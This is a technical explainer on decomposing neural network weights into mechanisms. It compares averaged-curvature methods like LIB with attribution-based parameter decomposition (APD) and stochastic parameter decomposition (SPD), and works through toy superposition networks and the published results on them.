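These five matrices are at right angles in parameter space. Their non-zero entries are in different columns, so multiplying the matching entries of any two matrices and adding the results gives zero. The mechanisms therefore have a cosine of 0 with each other, even though the neighbouring arrows they produce in the layer have a cosine of 0.31.

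When the features are equally common, the averaged-curvature matrix for the ten weights has eigenvalue 0.2 in the five-dimensional space that the mechanisms span and 0 in the other five dimensions. The average correctly separates the weight directions that matter from those that don't. But all directions in the mechanisms' space have the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors there could be any five perpendicular mixtures of the mechanisms.

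If the features are active with unequal frequencies, the non-zero eigenvalues are no longer tied. For frequencies of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the eigenvalues are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and their eigenvectors are the five mechanisms. A single average over the whole dataset therefore recovers every mechanism in this case, even though the layer stores its features in superposition.

A mechanism's eigenvalue is its frequency times the squared length of its gradient, so a common weak mechanism can have the same eigenvalue as a rare strong one. For example, a mechanism active on 90% of inputs with a gradient of length 1 has an eigenvalue of 0.9, and so does one active on 10% of inputs with a gradient of length 3.

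Near-ties are harmless if the mechanisms are exactly perpendicular, but can be as bad as exact ties if the mechanisms overlap even slightly. For example, two mechanisms might have gradients of equal length at 85° to each other. If the network uses one on 80% of inputs and the other on 20%, the first eigenvector is less than 2° from the common mechanism, and the second is about 7° from the rare one. If the split is 51% to 49%, the first eigenvector is 36° from the more common mechanism.

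Such overlaps are likely in deeper layers, where the incoming features may themselves share dimensions. The cosine between two rank-one mechanisms is the cosine between their reading directions multiplied by the cosine between their writing directions. In the example above, every feature has its own input, so the reading directions are perpendicular and the product is always zero. If each feature instead had the same reading and writing direction, and these directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, the mechanisms of neighbouring features would have a cosine of 0.10 and those of features two steps apart would have a cosine of 0.65.

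The derivation of the interaction basis averages the activations and the derivatives separately and multiplies the results, instead of using this ten-dimensional average. With equally common features, the average for the five inputs is 0.2 times the identity, and the average for the derivatives at the layer is 0.5 times the identity. The product gives all ten weight directions an eigenvalue of 0.1. The true eigenvalues are 0.2 for five of them and 0 for the other five, so the approximation no longer distinguishes the weights that matter from the free ones.

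The unequal frequencies don't fix the approximation either. Each of its eigenvectors correctly has a single non-zero column, but the entries in that column always lie along one of the same two perpendicular directions, so at most one of the five arrows can match. Averaging the two factors separately causes this loss, since the joint average recovered all five mechanisms from the same data. Separate averages don't preserve which input goes with which derivative, and that pairing is what matters in this network.

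### Few weight directions and many activation directions

In the comments on Apollo Research's summary, one reader saw a tension between singular learning theory, which suggests that training favours networks with few effective weight directions, and superposition, which means that layers have many activation directions. The reader thought it logically consistent for the best basis of the weights to be undercomplete (to have fewer members than the space has dimensions) while the best basis of the activations is overcomplete, but said the relationship to the data would then have to be "quite special (and potentially fragile)".

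In the pentagon network, five directions matter in a weight space with ten dimensions, and five directions matter in an activation space with two. Both are possible because W has one weight for every pair of an input and a neuron, so its weight space has more dimensions than the layer it feeds.

It also illustrates the reader's worry about fragility, because all five free directions depend on the features appearing one at a time. In the earlier example with features 1 and 3 active together, only output 2 is nonzero after the ReLU. The gradient on that input has arrow 2 in columns 1 and 3, which is not a combination of the five mechanisms. If every pair of non-neighbouring features sometimes occurs together, the outputs become sensitive to nine of the ten weight directions.

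How much this matters depends on how often such collisions happen. If they are rare, the four extra directions have small eigenvalues, and a researcher could treat them as nearly free. If they are common, the weight basis is barely undercomplete. The network would also make many errors on such data, so training would probably not produce this arrangement of arrows.

### When does the average recover the mechanisms?

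The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen at right angles, and they are unique only if their eigenvalues differ. So averaging fails to recover mechanisms that overlap, outnumber the dimensions or are equally strong. If the mechanisms are perpendicular and contribute different amounts, and no two of them feed the same output on the same input, the average recovers them exactly.

Averaging also loses nothing when every input has the same Jacobian, as in a network without nonlinearities, where the Jacobian is the weight matrix. This is why, as mentioned earlier, LIB provably makes the connections of such networks diagonal. Let W′ be the last weight matrix, adjusted to act on whitened activations. The Gram matrix of the final layer is then W′W′ᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the writing directions of W′. The averaged-curvature matrix of the previous layer is W′ᵀW′, whose eigenvectors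 are the reading directions. LIB therefore computes the SVD of W′, as Bushnaq and colleagues show.

LIB's clearest success in a nonlinear network also fits these conditions. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it found a direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. Each of the ten classes is either an animal or a vehicle, so the distinction is relevant to every image. The features along this path also interacted much more strongly with each other than the remaining features did. The positional directions in GPT2-small also track something present on every input.

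The LIB paper does not test this interpretation of the results. PCA, which uses no derivatives, also found the positional directions, so large variance alone might explain them.

The LIB paper also suggests, in a footnote, that a model's activation space could be split into subspaces, some with more sparsely active features than dimensions, and others with features that are often active and do not outnumber the dimensions. In such a model, an averaged basis could find the features that most inputs share but miss those that only a few inputs need.

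## How do APD and SPD choose components for each input?

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel worked on LIB in 2024. In January 2025 they published APD with Lee Sharkey, who had not worked on LIB. Neither the APD paper nor the SPD paper of June 2025 cites LIB, so the idea that APD was a response to LIB's poor results on language models is an inference from the order of events.

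Sharkey, one of APD's authors, told Filan that the method came from his own doubts about sparse autoencoders and Bushnaq's work on a possible foundation for decomposing networks. Bushnaq was the first author of both the degeneracy paper and the LIB paper, so that work may well include them, but Sharkey did not mention either. Sharkey had also been working on ways to decompose attention. He wanted a method that would apply to any architecture unchanged, whereas LIB had needed several adjustments for transformers.

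Braun and colleagues write that research on degeneracy directly inspired them, and the SPD paper names singular learning theory as a partial inspiration. Their debt to LIB is not explicit. According to the APD paper's list of contributions, Sharkey had the idea of splitting the weights into sparsely used directions and suggested the first versions of the losses. Bushnaq, with input from Mendel, developed the use of attributions and the argument from description length. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for flaws in the idea that a direction in parameter space can correspond to a single computation.

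### When is a component unused?

APD writes the network's weight vector θ* as a sum of C parameter components:

θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component is as long as the whole weight vector, so it can have non-zero entries in any layer. The components start at random values, and a faithfulness loss trains their sum to match the original weights. This loss adds up the squared differences between each original weight and the sum of the matching component entries. For simplicity, Braun and colleagues treat all the biases as one extra component that is always active.

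Every input shares the same components, but each input can use a different selection of them. Checking that the selected components alone add up to a network with almost the same output is not a sufficient test, because the unselected components could be arbitrary and cancel each other out. For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input. The components 2, 2 and −2 have the right sum, and the first alone reproduces the network exactly, even though the other two are an arbitrary pair that cancels.

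The same trick works at any scale. Braun and colleagues imagine a set of specialist networks, each good at one task but unrelated to the original network's mechanisms. Adding one leftover component can always make the set sum to the original network's parameters, and any input would then need only one specialist.

To rule this out, they require that ablating the unused components, partly or fully and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. In the example, removing only the −2 changes the weight from 2 to 4, so that component does not count as unused. They use the term "linear parameter decomposition" for methods that aim for both the correct sum and this kind of ablation. These methods assume that mechanisms add up in parameter space. Theories of computation in superposition support this assumption, but Braun and colleagues regard it as an open empirical question for realistic networks.

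### Estimating each component's effect

Testing every combination of ablations would take far too many runs of the network. APD instead uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on an input x. This estimate is the component's attribution:

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of [ ∇f_o(x) · P_c ]² ).

The gradient ∇f_o(x) lists the slope of output o with respect to each weight. Removing P_c from the network changes the weights by −P_c, so to first order it changes output o by −∇f_o(x) · P_c. The attribution is the root mean square of these changes across the outputs.

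This formula uses the same kind of curvature as the averaged methods. If J(x) is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, the squared attribution is P_cᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)P_c divided by the number of outputs. Its average over the dataset would depend on the data only through the averaged-curvature matrix, so, as with LIB's edge weights, we couldn't tell a strong effect on a few inputs from a weak effect on all of them. APD avoids this by using the attributions to select components before averaging.

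### The second forward pass

APD selects components with a method called batch top-*k*, which keeps those with the largest attributions across a batch of inputs. With *k* = 1.5 and 100 inputs, it keeps the 150 largest attributions, so it might keep three components for one input and only one for another. The researcher has to choose *k* in advance, and the results are sensitive to it.

APD then runs the network again on each input, using only the sum of the selected components. A minimality loss measures how far this output is from the original network's, and training changes the selected components to reduce the difference. Each training step therefore has two forward and two backward passes, one pair to compute the attributions and one to train the components.

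The pentagon network shows how this affects a single input. We chose the numbers for illustration, and as before we decompose only W and hold the multiplication by Wᵀ fixed. Suppose APD is partway through training. Component A has 0.7 times arrow 1 in its first column and zeros elsewhere. Component B has the other 0.3 of arrow 1 in its first column and all of arrow 2 in its second. Three more components each have one of the remaining arrows in its usual column, so all five add up to W.

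Now suppose feature 1 is present with value 1. Only output 1 is positive, at 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The slopes of output 1 with respect to W are arrow 1 in the first column and zeros elsewhere, so the product of these slopes is 0.7 with A, 0.3 with B and 0 with the rest. The root mean square over the five outputs gives attributions of 0.31 for A, 0.13 for B and 0 for the others.

If APD keeps one component for this input, it keeps A. On the second forward pass, output 1 is 0.7 − 0.31 = 0.39 instead of 0.69, so the minimality loss lengthens A's first column. The first column of the components' sum is now too long, so the faithfulness loss shortens that column in both A and B. On such inputs, the minimality loss lengthens only A's column again, so over many steps A can come to contain the whole column.

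Sharkey described this process in general terms to Filan. When two components share a mechanism, one usually has a slightly larger attribution. Selection favours that component, and training then increases its attribution on similar inputs.

Different computations can give the same output, so matching the final output may not be enough. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also train the second pass to reproduce some of the original network's hidden activations. They don't want to match all of them, because theory predicts that unused mechanisms add noise to a layer, and the nonlinearity then removes that noise. They have no principled rule for choosing which activations to match.

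They also tried a version without top-*k* that penalizes every attribution, but it worked less well, and they don't know why. Filan suggested training the discarded components to matter less on that input, but Sharkey did not recall trying this.

### Why count components per input?

Filan questioned why APD should minimise the number of components on each input rather than the total. One decomposition might use components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another. Another might use 1, 3 and 5 on both. APD's count would be three per input either way, although the first decomposition uses six components in total.

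Sharkey answered that we want few components overall, and that training on many inputs together should favour sharing. Filan replied that he couldn't see which part of the training would produce this. They eventually agreed that if the network uses the same weights on both inputs, training pulls both sets of components towards those weights, so the components merge.

A more direct reason comes from the faithfulness loss, since two full copies of one mechanism would add up to twice the mechanism and another component would have to cancel the extra copy. This is the 2, 2 and −2 arrangement again, which the stricter definition of an unused component excludes.

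Sharkey also described a case where counting per input helps. Two independent three-layer networks are packed into one, and each processes half the data. With six components, one for each network's part of each layer, every input needs only three, whereas components that mix the two networks would all be needed for every input.

### Simplicity and description length

Using few components per input is not enough on its own, because the whole network could be a single component. APD therefore also trains the selected components to be simple, meaning that their weight matrices have low rank and that they occupy few layers. Rank can't guide training directly, because it changes in jumps. Braun and colleagues replace it with the Schatten norm, which adds up powers of the singular values:

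simplicity loss = sum over selected components, layers and singular values λ of |λ|^p.

When *p* is below 1, concentrating strength in one singular value gives a lower penalty than spreading it over several. With *p* = 0.5, singular values of 2 and 2 give a penalty of 2.83, while values of 4 and 0 give 2. In the pentagon example, component B has rank two because its columns point in different directions. Its penalty is about 1.54, which falls to 1 once it loses its share of arrow 1.

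Computing an SVD of every component at every step would be slow. APD avoids this by storing each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and penalizing the strength of each piece. But the penalty also decreases when a component simply becomes weaker, which is a likely cause of shrinkage.

Minimality and simplicity both come from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best explanation of some data is the shortest one. Braun and colleagues apply it to the network's behaviour on each input. To describe that behaviour, we list the active components. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits, and stating its contribution takes α bits for each rank. The total is

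description length = sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank).

For example, suppose there are 1,024 rank-one components and α is 8. Stating every component's contribution would take 8,192 bits. If only five are active, we can name them and state their contributions in 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits.

The description length also determines whether two pieces belong in the same component. Suppose the network uses one rank-one piece on every input and another on half of them. As separate components, they take an average of 1.5 × 18 = 27 bits. As a single rank-two component, they take 10 + 16 = 26 bits, so merging them gives a shorter description. If α is 12 instead, separate components take 33 bits and the merged one takes 34, so the pieces should stay separate.

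The constant α therefore sets how finely the decomposition divides the weights. If α is zero, everything merges into the original weight vector, and if it is very large, every component has rank one. APD only approximates this ideal, using top-*k* in place of the number of active components and the Schatten norm in place of rank.

Filan illustrated a consequence of this with a car, whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever someone drives. APD might therefore treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car we want to explain, and he agreed that separating two mechanisms requires inputs that use one without the other.

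Description length also breaks the tie that kept averaging from finding the pentagon's mechanisms when all five features are equally common. A component that mixes features 1 and 2 has rank two, while a component for feature 1 alone has rank one, so the unmixed components give a shorter description of every input on which only one feature is active. APD does average its losses over the dataset, but only after selecting components and measuring their description length on each input.

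### Why SPD dropped gradient attributions

APD selects components using attributions, which are only first-order estimates. They describe the effect of a tiny change, while ablation removes the whole component. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that attributions can differ greatly from the effects of ablation when an attention softmax is saturated, the same concern a LessWrong reader had raised about LIB.

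Our own calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose two positions have attention scores of 10 and 0. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.99995. The slope of this weight with respect to the position's score is 0.000045, so the gradient-based estimate of the change when that score drops to 0 is about 0.00045. The weight actually falls to 0.5, a change more than a thousand times larger. APD could therefore leave out a component that the output depends on.

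Filan worried about the opposite error, that a gradient might make a car's brakes seem active even when the driver isn't using them, because pressing them slightly would slow the car. Sharkey thought the analogy might be reaching its limits. He explained that the gradient is meant to estimate the effect of removing the brakes, and said the team was keen to replace it with something better.

Sharkey also blamed gradient attributions for APD's trouble decomposing one small network, whose weights the researchers had written by hand. The APD paper offers a different explanation, which is that the network wasn't trained.

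In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that wrong attributions make APD select the wrong components and train them to do what other components should do. Top-*k* selection makes these errors harder to correct, because the second pass trains only the selected components. A small change in an attribution can also switch a component on or off abruptly, which makes training unstable.

Braun and colleagues had suggested two replacements, either averaging gradients along a path or learning how far to mask each component on each input. SPD takes the second approach. The team had already been using random ablations to check finished decompositions, and Heimersheim suggested training on an early version of that check.

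### Rank-one subcomponents and causal importance

SPD splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

V_c is the direction that subcomponent *c* reads from, and U_c is the direction it writes to. The number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's rank. The faithfulness loss works as in APD. SPD doesn't need a simplicity loss, since every subcomponent already has rank one and belongs to a single matrix. Storing these subcomponents also takes much less memory than storing a full copy of the weights for every component.

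For each input, SPD predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay intact, and a value of 0 means that we should be able to remove any fraction of it. At 0.95, we can remove up to 5%. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mask is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between g and 1.

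Measuring the true importance of every subcomponent would take too much compute, so SPD trains a very small neural network for each subcomponent to predict its importance. The network's only input is the product of V_c and the activations entering the matrix in the original model, a single number that measures how strongly the subcomponent reads from the current input.

This choice takes little compute, but the small network receives only the activations that go into a weight's effect, not the downstream derivative of the output. If later layers don't use what a subcomponent writes, its importance may stay higher than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest giving the importance functions information from the whole network.

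Training uses four losses:

- The faithfulness loss compares the sum of the subcomponents with the original weights.
- The stochastic reconstruction loss masks all the subcomponents at once and compares the output with that of the original network.
- The layerwise version masks the subcomponents of one matrix at a time and leaves the other matrices intact. It still compares the final outputs, but with less noise.
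- The importance loss adds up g^p over all subcomponents, for some positive *p*.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw of the masks per training step was enough. The layerwise loss, which masks one matrix at a time, should not change which decomposition is best. If the subcomponents add up to the original weights, masking one matrix is the same as masking all of them and drawing masks of 1 in the others.

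### One input with three subcomponents

In this invented example, SPD has split a rank-two matrix into three subcomponents. On one input, they contribute 2, 0.1 and 0 to the network's single output, which is therefore 2.1. The third contributes nothing because the input is at right angles to its reading direction. The subcomponents' current importance values are 1, 0.2 and 0.

The first mask must be 1, the second can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and the third anywhere from 0 to 1. One draw might give 1, 0.6 and 0.3, for an output of 2 + 0.06 + 0 = 2.06. Another might give 1, 0.25 and 0.95, for an output of 2.025. Both are close to 2.1, so the reconstruction loss is small.

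Suppose the importance loss is 0.01 times the sum of the g values. Lowering the second value from 0.2 to 0 would reduce this loss by 0.002 and increase the average squared error by about 0.0012, so training lowers that value. Lowering the first value from 1 to 0.8 would also reduce the importance loss by 0.002, but it would increase the error by more than 0.05, so the first value stays near 1. The third value is already 0, which doesn't harm the output.

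On another input, the same three subcomponents could have importance values of 0, 1 and 1. SPD keeps the same subcomponents for every input and changes only the limits on their masks.

### Random masks and the lazy solution

The reconstruction losses alone would allow a trivial solution in which g is 1 for every subcomponent on every input. Every mask would then be 1, and the masked network would equal the sum of the subcomponents. Once that sum matched the original weights, the reconstruction error would be zero, but we would not learn which subcomponents each input uses. The importance loss penalizes this solution. Setting every g to 0 would minimize the importance loss, but the masks would then scale down subcomponents that the output depends on, which would increase the reconstruction error.

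The weight of the importance loss still matters in practice. If it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active, and if it is too high, important ones get values well below 1. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that in an idealised setting without noise, where unused mechanisms have no effect, an infinitesimal positive weight should be enough to make the desired decomposition the best one. They also find that SPD is much less sensitive to this weight than APD is to *k*.

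SPD uses random masks because a fixed ablation can fail to reveal components that cancel. In the earlier example with components 2, 2 and −2, suppose the importance values are 1, 0 and 0 and the input is 1. Removing the last two components leaves the output at 2, so the decomposition seems to work. Independent random masks usually scale those two components by different amounts, so they no longer cancel, and the average squared error is 0.67. To eliminate this error, SPD would have to raise all three importance values to 1, for a total of 3. A single subcomponent with weight 2 gives the same output with a total of 1.

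With 20 unneeded subcomponents, there are more than a million ways to keep some and remove the others. SPD draws new masks at each training step instead of trying every option, so it samples many combinations of partial ablations.

Some mask combinations remain very unlikely. If all 20 importance values are 0, the chance that one draw puts all 20 masks below 0.1 is 1 in 10²⁰. Random masks are therefore good at detecting problems that appear under typical combinations, but they often miss rare combinations that cause damage. SPD's 2026 successor chooses masks adversarially instead, which means searching for the ones that do the most damage.

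Random masks also make mistakes easier to correct in SPD than in APD. Even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 almost always has a mask above 0, so it takes part in the computation and training can still adjust it. The importance functions use a hard sigmoid, and Bushnaq and colleagues give it a slight slope below 0 and above 1, where it would otherwise be flat, to keep training from stalling.

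The importance loss also behaves differently from the penalties in sparse autoencoders. If the penalty squares each value, a sparse autoencoder can reduce it from 1 to 0.5 by splitting a feature with activation 1 into two with activation 0.5. If SPD splits an important subcomponent into two halves, the output still depends on both, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to about 2. SPD's penalty also applies to importance rather than to the size of the weights, so it does not directly push subcomponents to shrink.

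Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that removing top-*k*, gradient attributions and the simplicity loss likely made SPD more robust than APD. They removed all three together, so we can't tell from their comparison how much each change matters.

A mechanism may span several ranks or layers, so after running SPD, researchers have to group subcomponents that are active on the same inputs into full parameter components. In toy models they can do this by inspection. For larger networks, Bushnaq and colleagues propose a clustering method based on the same description length as in APD.

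### Components that are not at right angles

The difference from averaging is clearest for a matrix that copies its input, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). In our example, half the inputs are (1, 0) and the other half are (0.5, 0.87), which is 60° away. The average curvature with respect to the weights depends on the average of each input times its transpose. This average has the same entries as the matrix in the earlier 60° example, so its eigenvectors again lie at 30° and 120°. If we split the weight matrix into two pieces, one for each of these input directions, every input needs both pieces.

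The matrix can also be split so that each input needs only one piece. The first piece has rows (1, −0.58) and (0, 0), and the second has rows (0, 0.58) and (0, 1). They add up to the original matrix. The second piece maps the input (1, 0) to (0, 0), and the first maps the input (0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0), apart from rounding. SPD can therefore give one piece an importance of 1 and the other an importance of 0 on each input. The total importance per input is then 1, compared with 2 when the matrix is split along the eigenvectors.

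The two reading directions in this better decomposition are 120° apart, so a method that requires perpendicular directions can't find them. The best perpendicular pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which needs an average of 1.5 pieces per input. APD and SPD don't require perpendicular directions, and they choose directions based on which pieces they can leave out on each input.

APD and SPD can also return more components than the rank of the matrix, which the pentagon network's five mechanisms require. Braun and colleagues point out that these components imply an overcomplete set of directions for the layer's activations but aren't overcomplete in parameter space. They expect any network to have fewer mechanisms than weights.

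Besides keeping the gradients for each input separate, a method needs to let several components add up on the same input. Braun and colleagues discuss work by Michaud and colleagues, who clustered a language model's gradients to find its basic skills. But when two mechanisms are active on the same input, their gradients add up, as in the earlier 45° example, and clustering can only assign the sum to a group. Parameter decomposition can explain the sum with two components, each of which may also appear alone on other inputs.

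Braun and colleagues also say that the trained components' reading directions should line up with the activations that enter a matrix, and their writing directions with the gradients of the output. The components therefore ignore directions in which the activations don't vary and directions that don't affect the output. LIB removes the same two kinds of direction, using one average for the activations and another for the derivatives. In APD and SPD, a component has to meet both conditions on the same input, which preserves the pairing between activations and gradients that separate averages lose.

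## Do APD and SPD recover known mechanisms in toy models?

Researchers test these methods on small networks whose mechanisms they think they already know. Braun and colleagues trained three kinds of toy network to test APD, and Bushnaq and colleagues then ran SPD on all three and on two harder variants. Both teams report success on the original three, but they disagree about a weight matrix in one of them, and later work casts doubt on what that network was computing.

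### Features in superposition

One target is the pentagon network, which reconstructs five features after passing them through a two-dimensional layer. The features interfere strongly in such a small layer, so both teams also trained a version with 40 features and a ten-dimensional layer. In the SPD experiments, each feature is present 5% of the time, with a random value between 0 and 1. The expected mechanisms are the single-column matrices described earlier, one for each feature.

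Two scores measure how well the learned components match the columns of W. For each column of W, the researchers find the component whose corresponding column is closest in direction. The mean max cosine similarity is the average cosine between each column of W and its best match. The mean L2 ratio is the average of the best match's length divided by the length of W's column. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both. For example, if a column of W is (3, 4) and its best match is (2.7, 3.6), the cosine is 1 and the ratio is 4.5/5 = 0.9.

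| Network | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, APD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

A cosine of 0.996 corresponds to an angle of about 5°, so both methods get the directions nearly right. They differ more in length, with APD's columns about 7% to 11% too short and SPD's within 1% of the correct length.

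Neither score measures what else a component contains. A single component holding all of W would score 1 for both direction and length, although it separates nothing, so we also need to look at the components themselves. In SPD's run on the five-feature network, five of the 20 available subcomponents learned one column each, and the other 15 ended up with almost no weight.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD gave this result across different random seeds and needed less tuning than APD. APD was brittle on the five-feature network. It worked only after Braun and colleagues computed attributions on the network built from APD's components instead of on the original network. This change did not help elsewhere. They blame interference between features for the brittleness.

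The SVD could not have passed this test because it can return at most two pieces for the smaller network and ten for the larger one.

### Why APD's components come out too short

Braun and colleagues call the missing length "shrinkage", after a similar effect in sparse autoencoders. APD's components still add up to W, so whatever is missing from one component must be in others.

They speculate that shrinkage is a compromise between the minimality loss, which is lower when the output is accurate, and the simplicity loss, which is lower when a component is weaker. A simplified calculation shows why this compromise would leave a component too weak. Suppose a component should have strength 1 but has strength *s*, with an output error of (1 − *s*)² and a simplicity penalty of 0.2*s*. The total is 0.2 at full strength and reaches its minimum of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 at *s* = 0.9. Close to full strength,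 the error grows with the square of the shortfall while the penalty falls in proportion to it, so a little shrinkage always lowers the total.

The simplicity loss counts only the components that APD selects for an input. The missing tenth can therefore be in unselected components, where it helps satisfy the faithfulness loss without adding to the simplicity penalty on that input.

Braun and colleagues suspect that interference makes this worse in the superposition networks. The original network's output contains noise from overlapping features, and the minimality loss trains the selected components to reproduce it, so each component may pick up small amounts of other features' mechanisms.

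SPD doesn't penalize the size of the weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this helps training as well as the components' final lengths. In APD, the size penalty shrinks components, which pulls their sum away from the original weights and forces other components to compensate. The penalty therefore works against the loss that keeps the sum close to the original weights.

### A layer that only copies its input

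Sparse autoencoders suffer from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary gives finer features, each active on fewer inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the problem clearest in a layer that applies one linear map to every input. A transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input, can describe such a layer with more and more specialised features, although the map never changes.

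Braun and colleagues had claimed that parameter decomposition avoids this problem, because the components must add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the claim by training the superposition networks with an identity matrix I, which copies its input, in the middle:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b).

The pentagon shows how the splitting would happen. When one feature is active, the input to I is that feature's arrow. A transcoder with five features can use one for each arrow, so it needs only one feature per input. A transcoder with two features would need both on most inputs. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though the layer only copies its input.

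Suppose we split I the same way, into five rank-one pieces that each read and write along one arrow. At strength 1, the pieces add up to 2.5 times I, which breaks faithfulness. At strength 0.4 they add up to I exactly, but then feature 1's piece passes on only 40% of arrow 1. The other four pieces supply the remaining 60%, so we can't remove them, and every input needs all five pieces when two would be enough.

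Other choices of five pieces don't help. A piece used only for feature 1 would have to return zero for the other four arrows. Those arrows span the whole plane, so only the zero matrix returns zero for all of them. W is also linear, but this argument doesn't apply to it because each feature has its own input to W, so a piece of W can act on one feature and return zero for the rest.

We should therefore expect W to have one subcomponent per feature and I to have as many subcomponents as its rank, for a total of 5 + 2 = 7 in the smaller network and 40 + 10 = 50 in the larger. SPD found exactly these numbers, and the spare subcomponents had negligible weight. For W, the direction score was 1.000 in both networks, and the length ratios were 0.992 and 1.031.

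Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD failed to learn the correct mechanisms here, but they give no scores for it. This failure shows that training can fail to reach a good decomposition even when the loss rules out a bad one in principle. It does not refute the argument about splitting, because APD uses the same faithfulness loss.

An identity matrix is the easiest case of a shared linear map, and the test covers only two small identity matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest inserting one into a language model, where researchers would know the right answer for that one layer.

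### A hundred functions and 50 neurons

The superposition networks store more features than they have dimensions, but they only have to give those features back. Braun and colleagues built another network to compute more functions than it has neurons. It receives 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and for each it has to return

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

A fixed random matrix W_E maps each input to its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A 50-neuron MLP layer reads from the stream through a matrix W_in and adds its result back through a matrix W_out. The transpose of W_E then maps the stream to the 100 outputs. Because the residual stream already carries xᵢ, the MLP only has to add ReLU(xᵢ).

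The trained network had a lower error than it would have if it gave each of its 50 neurons one function and ignored the other 50 functions. It seemed to compute all 100 functions, using several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They used a separate term because they suspected, but could not establish, that it might differ subtly from computation in superposition. They expected APD to find one mechanism for each function.

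They compare a component with the original network by calculating each neuron's contribution to each function. A neuron's contribution to function *i* is how strongly it reads input *i* multiplied by how strongly it writes to output *i*. For example, a neuron that reads with strength 0.5 and writes with strength 0.8 contributes 0.4. If a component has captured a function, the same neurons should contribute to that function as in the original network, and by similar amounts.

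APD started with 130 components because some "die" in training, meaning that they are no longer selected for any input. It learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and these components used the same neurons as the original network. The match was imperfect. Braun and colleagues did not expect a perfect one, since the original network's contributions can include interference that a single component would leave out. But there was shrinkage here as well.

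They attribute much of this shrinkage to batch top-*k*. For example, suppose APD must select 110 components for a batch of 100 inputs that happens to contain only 95 active features. At least 15 selections are then unnecessary, and training can spread a function over several of the extra components.

SPD matched the original network's neuron contributions more closely than APD did. It split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. When Bushnaq and colleagues set one input to 0.75 and the others to zero, only the matching subcomponent of W_in had high importance.

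The number 100 is weak evidence on its own, because SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix in this experiment. The network's design also makes such a split easy to find, because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent. For any W_in, we could therefore construct 100 rank-one pieces that each respond to only one of the 100 inputs. The result shows that SPD's training can find this split, but we learn little from it about how the neurons combine the inputs.

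### Removing half of the components

Braun and colleagues also tested whether APD's components are unnecessary when their functions are inactive, by ablating a random half of the components. In the "scrubbed" runs, they kept every component responsible for an active input. In the "anti-scrubbed" runs, they included those components in the half they removed.

The first test used 10,000 random ablations with input 42 set to 1 and all the others set to zero. Removing unrelated components barely changed the shape of the output. When the test was repeated on inputs like those in the training data, errors rose only slightly in the scrubbed runs but much more in the anti-scrubbed runs. This is better evidence than a match between weights because it tests what the components do in combination. It also supports the assumption that mechanisms add up in parameter space, at least for this network.

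However, the errors in both the scrubbed and anti-scrubbed runs formed two peaks. Braun and colleagues attribute this to components that partly carry a second function. Suppose a component mainly computes function 7 but also contributes to function 42. When only input 42 is active, a scrubbed run may remove this component as unrelated, which gives a higher error than keeping it. The anti-scrubbed runs split in the same way, because keeping this component preserves part of function 42 even after the main component for that function is removed.

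Their preliminary work suggested that better settings, a different loss or rank-one components might reduce this mixing. SPD's subcomponents all have rank one, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that its masks do not have the problem with secondary functions.

### The dispute over the output matrix

APD also split the output matrix W_out into 100 pieces, roughly one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents in W_out, and many of them were active even when only one input was active. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as a single component of rank 50 that carries the MLP's whole output back to the residual stream. They say the APD result was incorrect because *k* was poorly chosen.

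The SPD paper corrects its authors' own earlier result, since all three had also worked on APD. It states that they had not known in advance whether the right answer for W_out was one mechanism per function or a single block that works like the identity matrix in the previous test. This part of the experiment was therefore not a test against a known answer.

They prefer the block partly because SPD reproduces the original network's computations more cleanly, with less shrinkage, and partly because the block fits the predictions of a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time. The theory matters here because it predicts what a network should do with its output matrix, independently of either decomposition method.

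The argument about the copied arrows gives another reason, which is our own. Each function produces its own pattern of activity in the 50 neurons. A piece of W_out that serves only function 1 would have to return zero for the patterns of the other 99 functions. If those patterns span all 50 dimensions, as we expect, the piece must be zero, so W_out cannot be split exactly into 100 separate pieces. An approximate split could still exist, and APD's components were only approximate, since they had shrinkage and secondary functions.

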